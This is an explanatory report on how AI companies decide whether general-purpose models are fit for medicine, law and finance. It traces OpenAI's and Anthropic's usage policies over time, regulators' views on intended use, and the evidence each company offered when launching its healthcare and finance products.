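# How AI companies decide whether a general-purpose model is fit for medicine, law, finance and other high-stakes work

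## What is decided when a model enters a field of work

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is one that people can use for many kinds of work without retraining it for each one. As soon as such a model is released, anyone with an account can ask it to explain a blood test, draft a will or compare two pension funds, and will usually get an answer. Most countries license the people who give answers like these for a living, because a wrong one can ruin a client or injure a patient. The companies that make the models therefore have to decide how much their products should do in these fields. Sector entry means offering a model for work in a particular field, whether through a dedicated product, through marketing or by permitting customers to use it there.

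These decisions usually involve a developer, which trains the model and sets the terms on which others use it, and a deployer, which uses the model in a product or service. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. In their examples, OpenAI and Anthropic supply models through a programming interface, and the payments company Klarna runs a customer assistant on OpenAI's models. However, a deployer that heavily modifies a model may take on a supplier's duties under European law, and a developer that builds its own product for hospitals fills both roles.

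### No purpose on arrival

Older products in these fields have a stated purpose. A drug company must test a drug against a named condition before selling it. A credit-scoring model, which estimates how likely a borrower is to default, follows a similar order. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, says good development "generally begins with a clear statement of purpose". Validation generally comes before first use. A bank that urgently needs to use a model before then should limit its use or monitor it more closely, and a bank that wants to extend a model to a new use should consider analysing that use separately. The regulators add that even a sound model can carry high risk if misapplied.

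The regulators' guidance does not bind banks, and it excludes generative AI, which the regulators considered too new and too quick to change. A bank's chatbot is still subject to the bank's general risk controls, but not to the routine the guidance describes for a credit-scoring model.

A general-purpose model comes first, and people then find purposes for it. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) contrasts a program trained only to classify tumours with a "foundation model", another name for a general-purpose model, which it likens to a Swiss army knife. For the tumour classifier, a regulator can often describe in some detail what a well-designed tool looks like and who should use it. Nobody can list every use of the foundation model, but Coglianese and Crum grant that developers can foresee a broad range of uses, and that the range narrows once someone builds a note-taking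 program for doctors on top of the model. Developers can expect, for example, that people will ask a general-purpose model about their symptoms.

The same model can also be used in very different products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, pointed out that one foundation model could support both a program that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. According to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), developers typically do not create such models for an individual product or intend them as medical devices. Other firms adapt the models for specific products.

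The contrast with drugs and devices has an exception, because doctors regularly use approved products for purposes that no regulator approved. But such a product has passed a test for at least one use, and a licensed person decides whether the patient gets it. A chatbot can answer a medical question without having passed any test for medical use and without a licensed person being involved.

### Four decisions

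A model's entry into a field involves at least four decisions, though it looks like a single step from outside. A company can make these decisions separately and even inconsistently.

One decision is what the model will answer, which the developer settles through training and written rules of behaviour. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The October 2025 edition requires the model to follow the instructions of users and business customers except in specific categories, where it must refuse or give a safe version of an answer (OpenAI, 2025). An earlier edition had a rule specifically for licensed work, which the blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists as "Provide information without giving regulated advice". Zvi records that OpenAI placed it at "developer level".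 OpenAI uses "developer" for a customer who builds on its models, so the label suggests that a business could change this rule for its own product but an ordinary user could not. The deployer therefore has some say over what the model answers, within limits that the model's maker sets. Users also have a little, because carefully worded prompts sometimes get round the safeguards, as Coglianese and Crum note.

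Another decision is what customers may build with the model. The developer grants or withholds permission in its usage policy, the contractual rules on what its models may do for others, and the deployer decides whether to go ahead, and for whom. Permission can become a selling point. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* quotes lawyers who see experienced customers studying these policies when they negotiate a licence. It also reports that some suppliers have banned every use that the European Union's AI Act classes as "high-risk", meaning uses that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as screening job applicants. But a contractual ban does not stop an employee from pasting CVs into a general assistant, and management may never hear of it.

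A developer also decides which products to sell directly to a sector. It builds or packages a product for the field it has chosen and puts its own name on it. A company that charges law firms for a research product is making a claim about legal research that it would not be making if it only permitted such research on its model. The buyer still decides how to use the product. A hospital, for example, chooses which wards and staff will use it and what checks to apply.

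Finally, the developer decides what to disclaim. Its terms may state that nothing the model produces is medical or legal advice, or that certain uses fall outside the product's purpose. The developer writes the disclaimer for the model, and the deployer writes one for whatever it has built. A disclaimer may shift the blame for a bad answer, but it doesn't improve the answer. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comment on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy and is not guidance. According to a law firm summary, Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the paper suggests that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an output any less of an instruction, and that avoiding words such as "should" and "recommend" doesn't help if the output is specific and personal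 enough to act on.

A company can be permissive in some of these decisions and restrictive in others. It could let its model answer questions about blood thinners and sell hospitals a tool for writing up notes, but forbid customers to build a dosing app and state in its terms that the model is not for medical use. So a company's refusal to sell a diagnostic product is weak evidence that people aren't getting diagnoses from its model.

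### Fitness

In this report, a model is fit for a task if it does the task well enough for particular users in a particular setting, compared with what those users would otherwise have. How well it must do depends on how much harm an error would do. Nobody can say whether a model is "good enough for medicine" without knowing the task, the users and the setting.

A model might state that an adult may take up to four grams of paracetamol (acetaminophen) in 24 hours, which is the usual limit for a healthy adult. A hospital pharmacist reads this with the patient's record open, sees a weight of 42 kilograms and a history of liver disease, and sets a lower dose, losing perhaps a minute. A man with toothache reads the same sentence alone at night. He has been taking a cold remedy all day without knowing that it also contains paracetamol, so he counts only the tablets. An overdose can destroy the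 liver, and he may feel fairly well while it does. The sentence is correct as a general statement, but the risk depends on who reads it, what else that person knows, and whether anyone will catch a mistake.

The FDA's discussion paper uses similar criteria. It would grade a function by how far it goes from giving information towards acting on its own, and by how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. Functions for patients may rank as riskier than those for professionals because, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports, patients may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, gives two of the paper's examples. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting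 basal insulin, the long-acting kind that diabetics take, ranks high, even though the software only supplies information in both cases.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the user matters as much as this reasoning implies. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put questions about health and personal finance to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of the time. People with professional experience in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients at low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another AI model scored each answer for safety on a seven-point scale, once without the client's profile and once with it. Without the profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". With it, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe",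 for the highly vulnerable clients. They scored 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable, so scoring without the profile had, if anything, slightly understated how safe the answers were for that group.

The gap narrowed but did not close when the researchers added up to five personal details to the question, as users might do to explain their circumstances. The exact numbers deserve little weight because the study was exploratory, the scores came from an automated judge, and nobody checked them against a large set of expert ratings. The direction of the effect is more believable because it held across all three models and both subjects.

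If fitness depends on all this, testing a bare model can settle only part of the question. The FDA seems to agree. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency describing an approach that would evaluate the final product as people will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone".

A model may be better or worse than what its users would otherwise have. The pharmacist has reference books and colleagues, so a model must be quick or accurate to be worth consulting. The man with toothache may have only the leaflet in the packet, a search engine, or a telephone line with a long queue. A model that is worse than a pharmacist could still be better than what he has, but it could also be worse than the leaflet if it sounds so sure that he never reads it. Caution can also do harm. According to Hall Render, the FDA counts it as a harm when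 software sends people to seek care they do not need, as well as when it delays care they do need.

### Intended use

Much product-safety law rests on intended use, a simpler idea than fitness. Intended use, called "intended purpose" in European law, is what the supplier says a product is for. The EU's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page on the AI Act, is based on the supplier's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. The American rule on medical products is somewhat broader. *Meaning of intended uses*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, bases intended use on the seller's "objective intent", which can be shown by advertising, the product's design or the circumstances of its sale. The seller's knowledge that buyers use a product for something else can also be evidence, but a firm with an authorised device does not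 take on a new intended use merely because it knows that health professionals use the device for another purpose.

Regulating a product by its intended purpose works well enough for an insulin pump, because the maker says what the pump is for and the regulator checks whether it does that safely. This is much harder with a general-purpose model. The AI Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so it is unclear what to measure when a system has no particular purpose. The FDA raised a similar problem in 2024, when it warned that uncertainty about the limits of a product's output can make it hard to confirm the bounds of its intended use and to assign its level of risk. The use can also change during a conversation, which may begin with general facts about a drug and end, ten messages later, with something very like an instruction to take it.

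Lawyers disagree about who determines the intended purpose of a general-purpose model. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance, quoted in CEE Legal Matters, thinks a supplier could argue that failing to prevent a use is different from designing a system for it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) holds that users define a general-purpose tool's intended purpose when they determine its specific use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the supplier more responsibility. If a company presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding such uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's examples and marketing promote them.

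The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. Still, the Commission's reading seems closer to how companies sell these products, since a firm that advertises an assistant for everything has stated what the assistant is for. But this reading may reward firms for excluding whole fields on paper, including tasks where the model would do more good than harm.

### The kinds of evidence

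Most evidence about fitness covers only part of the relation between model, task, user and setting. Usage policies and launch statements record what a developer permits and promises. Figures on use and revenue measure demand, and therefore the commercial pressure to enter a field. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, test the model on the task but usually leave out the user. Independent researchers often test models with vignettes, short invented cases such as a list of symptoms, in which they can vary one detail at a time. Experiments with volunteers include the person who has to understand the answer and act on it. Trials in live service add the clinic or office, with its workload and existing checks. Incident reports and court records document actual harm, but usually not how often the same model did the same job without a problem.

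## Usage policies and internal review rules

A developer's usage policy is the most direct public record of how it allows others to use its models in medicine, law or finance. OpenAI began in 2020 by approving its customers' products one at a time. It now mostly sets conditions and monitors whether customers meet them.

### From approval to conditions

When OpenAI first opened GPT-3, an early language model, to outside businesses, every customer had to pass a "mandatory production review" before launching an application. OpenAI asked whether it supported the proposed use, how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the customer planned to handle misuse.

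OpenAI ruled out almost all medical use. *Doctor GPT-3*, by Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire, quotes guidelines from that period in which OpenAI called healthcare "high stakes" because "people rely on accurate medical information for life-or-death decisions". OpenAI also listed diagnosis as an unsupported use. The three, who worked at the health-technology company Nabla, tried GPT-3 on medical tasks anyway. It missed a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and endorsed suicide in a mock counselling session, so the exclusion was plainly right for that model.

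OpenAI's "detailed case-by-case requirements" date from March 2021, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). Developers could read the guidelines, but Tingiris (2021), in *Exploring GPT-3*, warned that they would only find out whether OpenAI allowed an application by submitting it. The pre-launch form required a short video of the product in use, including its response to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI also asked who the users were, how long the inputs and outputs could be, and what safeguards the developer had added. It usually replied within two business days. A reviewer could probably tell from this whether a product would produce spam, but two minutes of video could not show how often a medical app was wrong.

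OpenAI then loosened the process in steps. In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped its waiting list but kept reviewing applications before launch. It later replaced the long form with a simpler one, on which it asked developers to "confirm that your product complies". From 25 October 2022 they no longer had to wait for an answer. On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register applications at all and said it would look for violations with automated and manual checks.

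OpenAI gave several reasons for ending pre-launch review. Its staff wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that they wanted effective safety requirements while "minimizing excessive friction" for developers. When the company publicised the change in March 2023, it said improved automated monitoring had "unlocked" it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* quotes another reason, that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also spoke of wanting to be "super friendly to developers". The number of developers must have mattered too, since tens of thousands were already using the interface in 2021.

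The approval rate is weaker evidence than it looks because developers had read the guidelines, and many presumably never built the products that OpenAI would have refused. Monitoring also works much better for some harms than for others. Software can often recognise hateful text from the text alone, but it cannot distinguish a wrong dose from a right one without information about the patient.

OpenAI still requires prior approval in some cases. It reviews apps that run inside ChatGPT before it publishes them, as OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* explains, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025) adds that the apps must comply with the usage policies. Some developers have complained that approval is slow, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps*. The November 2026 policy also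 requires approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. A business that sells a medical or legal product on its own website does not need such approval.

### How OpenAI's wording changed

In February 2023 OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) treated medicine more strictly than law or finance. A business could offer tailored legal or financial advice if a qualified person reviewed it. It could not tell people that they had or did not have a health condition, or how to treat one, and OpenAI made no exception for answers a doctor had checked. OpenAI's reason, quoted in Mondaq's *OpenAI's ChatGPT API*, was that its models were "not fine-tuned to provide medical information". Consumer products in all three fields also had to carry a disclaimer about the use of AI and its limitations.

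In January 2024, OpenAI began applying the same rule to medicine as to law and finance. A business could give tailored advice in any of these fields if a qualified professional reviewed it and the business disclosed the AI's role and limitations. In its changelog, OpenAI describes the revision only as clearer and more "service-specific" guidance, but it allowed medical start-ups to do something previously banned, provided they met these conditions. OpenAI was stricter in the GPT Store, its catalogue of customised versions of ChatGPT, where it banned products "performing regulated activities" (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*).

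The next major rewording, in October 2025, produced one set of rules for all of OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbade "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional had "appropriate involvement", a vaguer requirement than review. The clause no longer explicitly required disclosure of the AI's role. It also no longer named financial advice, which it now covers only where the law requires a licence to give it. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, connected the revision with new laws in California and other states on professional oversight of AI.

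The betting platform Kalshi then posted that ChatGPT would stop giving health and legal advice, which Karan Singhal of OpenAI denied. According to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air, No ChatGPT Health or Legal Information Ban*, Singhal said that the terms were not new and that "Model behavior remains unchanged". So OpenAI had rewritten its rule about professional advice without changing how ChatGPT answered requests for it.

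The current version took effect on 20 November 2026. It again restricts tailored advice of the kind that requires a license unless a professional is appropriately involved, but the restriction is now on "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice". It also forbids customers from implying that the AI holds credentials. Read literally, the 2025 rule could have barred someone from asking ChatGPT for a personal diagnosis. The 2026 rule doesn't cover that user because it applies to people who build or offer tools for others.

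OpenAI also changed a companion rule, which in 2025 barred the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The 2026 rule refers to "actions" instead, and covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. The change matters for agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. An agent that files a court document arguably hasn't made a decision, but under the new rule it has taken a high-stakes action. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) calls the changes for high-stakes uses clarifications, which seems an understatement.

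### Anthropic's high-risk requirements

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long written its conditions in more detail. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* imposes special requirements on anyone who uses Claude to make a "High-risk AI Recommendation" in one of eleven areas:

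| Area | What the requirements cover |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advice on a person's rights, liabilities or particular case; documents for that person to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosis; starting, stopping or adjusting treatment; interpreting a person's symptoms or test results |
| Finance | Personal recommendations on specific investments; personal tax advice and tax returns |
| Credit | Granting, refusing, pricing or withdrawing credit; producing credit scores |
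| Insurance | Underwriting, pricing, claims and coverage decisions |
| Housing | Judging rental and purchase applications; ending tenancies; eviction and foreclosure |
| Employment | Hiring, promotion, pay, shifts, performance reviews and dismissal |
| Education and credentials | Admissions, most high-stakes grading, professional licences, misconduct findings |
| Healthcare access | Priority for triage and waiting lists; eligibility for care |
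| Public benefits and services | Eligibility for benefits or assistance, and the amounts |
| Legal status and adjudication | Outcomes of civil and administrative cases and arbitrations; immigration, asylum and citizenship |

Anthropic's requirements for high-stakes uses don't cover criminal justice because the company forbids its customers to use Claude for criminal justice decisions. Separate requirements apply when Claude controls equipment that could injure someone.

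In each of the eleven areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it, or before anyone acts on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change it, enough training or experience to judge it, and a licence if the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for its accuracy. The business must clearly tell the person who receives the advice, or whom the decision concerns, that AI helped to produce it, but need not name Claude.

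Many uses are excluded from the requirements. Businesses may offer general information without review, such as how a drug works or what a law provides, as long as they do not apply it to an individual's circumstances. Claude may also explain a diagnosis or decision that a qualified person has already given. Internal drafting, research and summarising are also exempt if the output is not itself the recommendation someone receives. A law firm can therefore have Claude draft a memo for its lawyers without the required review, but the requirement applies when the advice goes to the client.

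Anthropic makes a further exception for some decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the individual. Where the law permits, a business can let Claude pay an insurance claim, approve coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, admit someone to a healthcare programme, or grant a public benefit, all without human review. A partial payment does not qualify. The exception presumably exists because a wrong approval mostly costs the payer, while a wrong refusal hurts the applicant. Loan approvals are sensibly not on the list, since a loan doesn't benefit someone who can't repay it.

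These rules grew out of a shorter set from September 2023. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned automated decisions about credit, jobs and housing, and required professional review of legal, medical and financial advice to consumers. The June 2024 version, the *Usage Policy* (2024), replaced the bans with conditions and applied them to seven areas, including insurance, academic testing and automatically published journalism. This only partly reversed the bans, because a decision that a person reviews is not fully automated. In *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), Anthropic said it created the new category because some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and need specialised expertise.

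In September 2025 Anthropic narrowed the scope of the requirements. *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that they applied to output that consumers would see, and not to dealings between businesses. This left some awkward cases, such as an employer ranking job applicants for its own managers. The applicants would not see the ranking, but it could keep them from getting the job. The 2026 version settles this with a test of whether the recommendation concerns a particular individual, and it explicitly names candidate ranking. Anthropic also dropped journalism from the list and relaxed the qualifications required of the reviewer. In 2024 the reviewer had to be a "qualified professional" in the field, but relevant experience can now be enough where the law does not require a licence.

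### Rules for a company's own products, and for models it gives away

OpenAI and Anthropic address these policies to their customers. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, whose second version came out in 2022, is a rulebook for its own product teams. One of its goals is that a system should be "fit for purpose", meaning that it is a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve. Teams must document this for each intended use. If later evidence shows that the system is not fit for a use, they must fix the problem, withdraw the system, or tell customers and stop presenting it as suitable for that use. This is closer to a test of fitness than anything in the two usage policies, although it is hard to apply to a general assistant.

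Microsoft also sends "sensitive uses" to a central team for review. The category includes systems that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, or cause physical or psychological injury, so it should cover most medical and credit products. Microsoft's 2024 transparency report put the number of cases since 2019 in the hundreds. That figure indicates the reviewers' workload but not how much evidence they demanded.

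Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download its Llama models. The licence forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine, law and other professions, but Meta cannot monitor or switch off a model that a company runs on its own computers.

### A blood-test app under both sets of rules

Suppose a start-up builds an app for people who take regular medication. A woman on levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, uploads a blood test showing a high level of TSH, which usually means she is getting too little of the drug. The app suggests raising her daily dose from 75 to 100 micrograms. This may be right, but she may also have been missing tablets or taking them with a calcium supplement that blocks absorption. In that case, a higher dose could later be too much and disturb her heart rhythm. A doctor would ask about this before changing the dose.

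OpenAI would very probably have turned the app down in 2020. Its February 2023 wording prohibited the app because the app gives instructions for treating a condition. From January 2024 the start-up could have offered it with professional review and a disclosure. The current policy requires a licensed professional's "appropriate involvement" if local law reserves such advice for licensed people. OpenAI does not define that phrase, so a cautious start-up would have a doctor approve every suggestion, while a bolder one might argue that it is enough for a doctor to design the dosing rules and check a sample of conversations each week. If the app also sent the new prescription to a pharmacy by itself, the rule on high-stakes actions would apply too.

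Anthropic's policy is clearer about this case. The app interprets an individual's test result and recommends a dose, and both uses are on the policy's medical list. A qualified person, with a licence if the law requires one, must review the suggestion before the woman sees it, and she must be told that AI produced it. Having a doctor sample conversations afterwards would not meet the review requirement. The exception for favourable decisions would not apply even if the app told her that her result was fine and she could stay on 75 micrograms, because the app would still be interpreting her test.

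The start-up could avoid the requirement by changing the business it had planned. The app could explain what TSH measures without commenting on her result, or the start-up could sell it to clinics, whose doctors would treat the suggestion as a draft.

A developer with a similar product asked on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *API usage policy*, "how would a qualified professional review streaming private chat messages?" The app acted as an "expert longevity doctor" in a chat window. By the developer's account, OpenAI's legal department accepted the app on the condition that it gave only general information, made no medical recommendations and stored no personal data, and a disclaimer would not have been enough. This is one anonymous person's report of a private exchange, but it suggests that the review condition may push live chat products towards general information, since few developers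 could afford to have a doctor review every message.

The woman could also paste her blood test into ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI's policy governs how customers use its services, so it doesn't require OpenAI to have a doctor review what ChatGPT tells her. Anthropic's policy does bind individuals who use its apps, but its review requirement makes little sense when the user is also the patient. The answer she gets depends on the model's training and on separate rules such as OpenAI's Model Spec. She might therefore receive, with no review, the same suggestion that the start-up could not send her without a doctor.

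There is some justification for the difference, because an app that presents itself as a medication adviser invites more trust than a general assistant does, and its maker has chosen to profit from that trust. But if the suggestion is wrong, the woman is worse off with the general assistant, because no doctor will have checked it.

### Standards, enforcement and liability

Neither company's policy sets a minimum accuracy or names a test that a model must pass before a customer uses it for high-stakes advice. An app that is wrong once in five suggestions faces the same conditions as one that is wrong once in five thousand. OpenAI's 2023 remark about fine-tuning at least gave a reason based on the model's abilities. The present rules depend on the kind of advice the product gives and, in OpenAI's case, on whether that advice requires a licence, so they would not tighten if a new model were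 worse at medicine than the last one.

One defence of this approach is that a developer can't test thousands of products it has never seen, while a competent reviewer can check a product's output. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the reviewer has time to check properly and will notice a plausible mistake. Neither policy sets a minimum for review time or for how reliably reviewers must catch mistakes.

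Enforcement has a similar gap. OpenAI can withdraw access from customers who break its rules, though they can appeal. Anthropic can warn customers or slow, limit or end their service, and safeguards in its products block some outputs as they occur. Both companies monitor use, but doctors normally review the model's answers in the customer's own systems, so the developer can see a suggested dose without knowing whether anyone checked it. Neither policy requires customers to submit proof of review.

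AI companies can miss violations of their rules even when those violations are public. *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the technology news site TechCrunch surveyed the GPT Store and found many products that appeared to break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI ran the store and could inspect every listing. A developer seems unlikely to do better at enforcing review procedures inside other companies.

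The policies may do more to settle who is to blame. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes the usage policy part of the user's contract, so breaking the policy breaches the contract. If the blood-test app harms someone and no doctor reviewed its advice, the model's developer can say that the start-up broke the agreement. Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 policies made the customer's business responsible for the accuracy of what it delivered, and the current policy makes the qualified reviewer responsible.

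Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes disclaimers as one way OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shift liability to users. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen quoted in the article, thinks people bear some responsibility for understanding that a machine is not their lawyer or doctor. Decca Muldowney and the linguist Emily Bender are more hostile. In *ChatGPT gave you bad medical advice?*, they agree that nobody should use a chatbot for medical or legal advice, but they sum up OpenAI's October 2025 wording as "That's on you".

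The criticism applies more to the 2025 wording than to the 2026 wording. OpenAI can no longer easily claim that a patient broke the advice rule by asking a question, but it has long told people in its general terms of use not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice. Courts have not yet decided how much such terms protect a company.

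## What companies say when they enter or decline a sector

When an AI company starts selling to hospitals or banks, it usually publishes an announcement that describes the product, names some tests and quotes pleased customers. The announcement is advertising, but it is often also the fullest public explanation of why the company thinks its model is ready. It is good evidence of the reasons the company was willing to give, and of the purpose a regulator might hold the company to, but poor evidence of which reasons were decisive. The announcement would probably read the same whether the company launched because its model passed a test, because a rival was about to launch, or both.

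### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced a separate health section of ChatGPT on 7 January 2026. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), it invited users to connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health so that they could feel "more informed, prepared, and confident". It also said that Health "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

Some of the features come close to that limit. OpenAI suggested using Health to understand recent test results, prepare for appointments, plan a diet and compare insurance options. If a user connects a record showing an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over about three months) of 6.8% and asks what it means, an accurate explanation has to mention that 6.5% or more, confirmed by a second test, usually means diabetes. ChatGPT can add that only a doctor can diagnose the condition, but the user has still learned roughly what a doctor would have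 told her.

As evidence of quality, OpenAI cited its work with more than 260 physicians, who had commented on the model's answers over 600,000 times in two years. That number reflects effort, but it doesn't show how often the model is wrong. OpenAI also said it evaluates the model with HealthBench, its own benchmark of health conversations, which physicians helped to write. It gave no HealthBench score and did not say what score would have been too low for a launch. It was more specific about privacy, promising separate storage, extra encryption and no training on health conversations. These measures protect users' data but don't prevent bad answers.

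OpenAI first offered Health to a small group from a waiting list. It excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom without giving a reason, and planned to open the product to everyone else "in the coming weeks".

### The physician comparison and the US release

The wide release took more than six months, during which OpenAI published its most substantial evidence, in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health conversations, with unlimited time and access to the internet but not to AI. A separate panel of physicians compared those answers with answers from several OpenAI models, across 3,500 reviewed responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users get, above the physicians on accuracy, communication and the other criteria, and found that it less often missed warning signs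 or failed to ask for context it needed.

Comparing ChatGPT with physicians who have unlimited time sets a high standard, since most people who ask it about a rash don't have that alternative. But the physicians, like ChatGPT, were writing to someone they could not examine. The panel judged the text of the answers, and nobody checked whether a patient understood the advice or got better.

OpenAI also reported a 71% fall over two months in the share of health responses in live traffic that its automated monitors flagged for possible factual problems. The text gives neither the starting rate nor the final one, so the fall could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. The difference matters because OpenAI puts health traffic at billions of messages a week, so even one flawed answer in a thousand would mean something like a million a week.

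On 23 July 2026 OpenAI began offering the product to all adult users in the United States, under the name Health in ChatGPT. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that more than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the separate section, so OpenAI now lets ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. ChatGPT can compare a new lab result with old ones, or take a recent injury into account when someone asks about weekend plans.

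In its July announcement, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT supports professional care without replacing it, can make mistakes, and should not be the last word on medical decisions. It did not repeat its January sentence about diagnosis and treatment. The change may be only an editor's choice, but the new wording sets a softer limit, because a product could support a doctor's care and still offer a diagnosis.

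In its July announcement, OpenAI also says that physicians "extensively tested" Health with connected data before release. This test is the most relevant to the new product, but OpenAI published no results from it. Connected records can contain errors. OpenAI warns that a medication may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it, and a model that relies on the list could then give otherwise sound advice about the wrong drugs. The June comparison does not show how well ChatGPT handles such errors, because OpenAI describes it as a test of health conversations and does not mention connected records. It also did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer model that paying users got in July. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported only that each beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a harder version of its benchmark.

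### Claude for Healthcare

Anthropic announced its own healthcare product four days after ChatGPT Health. Kahn (2026) noted in *Fortune* that Anthropic had timed the announcement for the start of the JPMorgan Healthcare Conference, an annual meeting of investors and health companies. Fierce Healthcare's *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare to turbocharge AI efficiency* quotes Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, who described the field as one of the company's largest bets. These facts suggest that the conference and the market had some influence on the launch date, though they don't show that the product was unready.

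Anthropic at first stated a bolder purpose than OpenAI had. The first version of *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences* offered Claude to healthcare providers, insurers "and consumers" for "medical purposes", through products that meet the requirements of HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. Anthropic later replaced consumers with health technology companies in that sentence, and added another that offered individuals tools to "understand and navigate" their health data. "Medical purposes" is very close to the phrase European law uses to define a medical device, so a company that wants to stay out of that category has good reason not to use it when describing a product for the general public.

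Insurers can use Claude to check doctors' requests for prior authorisation, the approval an insurer gives before it will pay for a treatment, and to propose a decision for their staff to review. Clinics can use it to sort messages from patients and pick out those that need immediate attention. OpenAI sells to the same customers through OpenAI for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians, which it says help with documentation, research and care delivery.

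Individual subscribers in the United States can connect their records and have Claude explain test results "in plain language". Anthropic says it designed Claude to add disclaimers, admit uncertainty and send people to professionals for personal guidance. Like the maker of the blood-test app, a start-up that used Claude to interpret results would need a qualified reviewer. The HbA1c example suggests that explaining a result is often only slightly different from interpreting it, though Anthropic might argue that the distinction matters.

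Anthropic cited its own honesty tests and two benchmarks, MedCalc for medical calculations and MedAgentBench for AI agent tasks in a simulated medical setting. It said that detailed simulations correlate "most closely to real-world usefulness" but cited no study to support this. The benchmarks are relevant to a billing department or a clinician, but neither tests whether a subscriber would understand an explanation of their blood test.

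### Finance

Anthropic had entered finance earlier, on 15 July 2025. In *Claude for Financial Services* (2025), it offered professionals a product for analysing markets, doing research and making investment decisions, and named no excluded uses. It said its models beat other leading models on a finance benchmark from Vals AI, a company that tests models, but gave no score.

Anthropic reported that an agent another company had built on Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on complex Excel tasks. That was impressive in 2025, but the agent still failed about one task in six, so its value depended on whether an analyst could find the mistakes faster than she could build the spreadsheet herself. Anthropic addressed this by linking every claim to its source. The links make it easy to check that Claude copied a revenue figure correctly, but they are much less help in catching a formula that discounts the wrong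 year's cash flow.

Peter Zaffino, the chief executive of the insurer AIG, said that in early rollouts Claude had cut the time to review business more than fivefold, and that the accuracy of AIG's data had risen from 75% to over 90%. These figures are the most useful because they compare the model with what the customer had before. Few launch claims make that comparison, which is needed to judge fitness. But AIG chose the figures, and the announcement does not define accuracy or give the number of cases.

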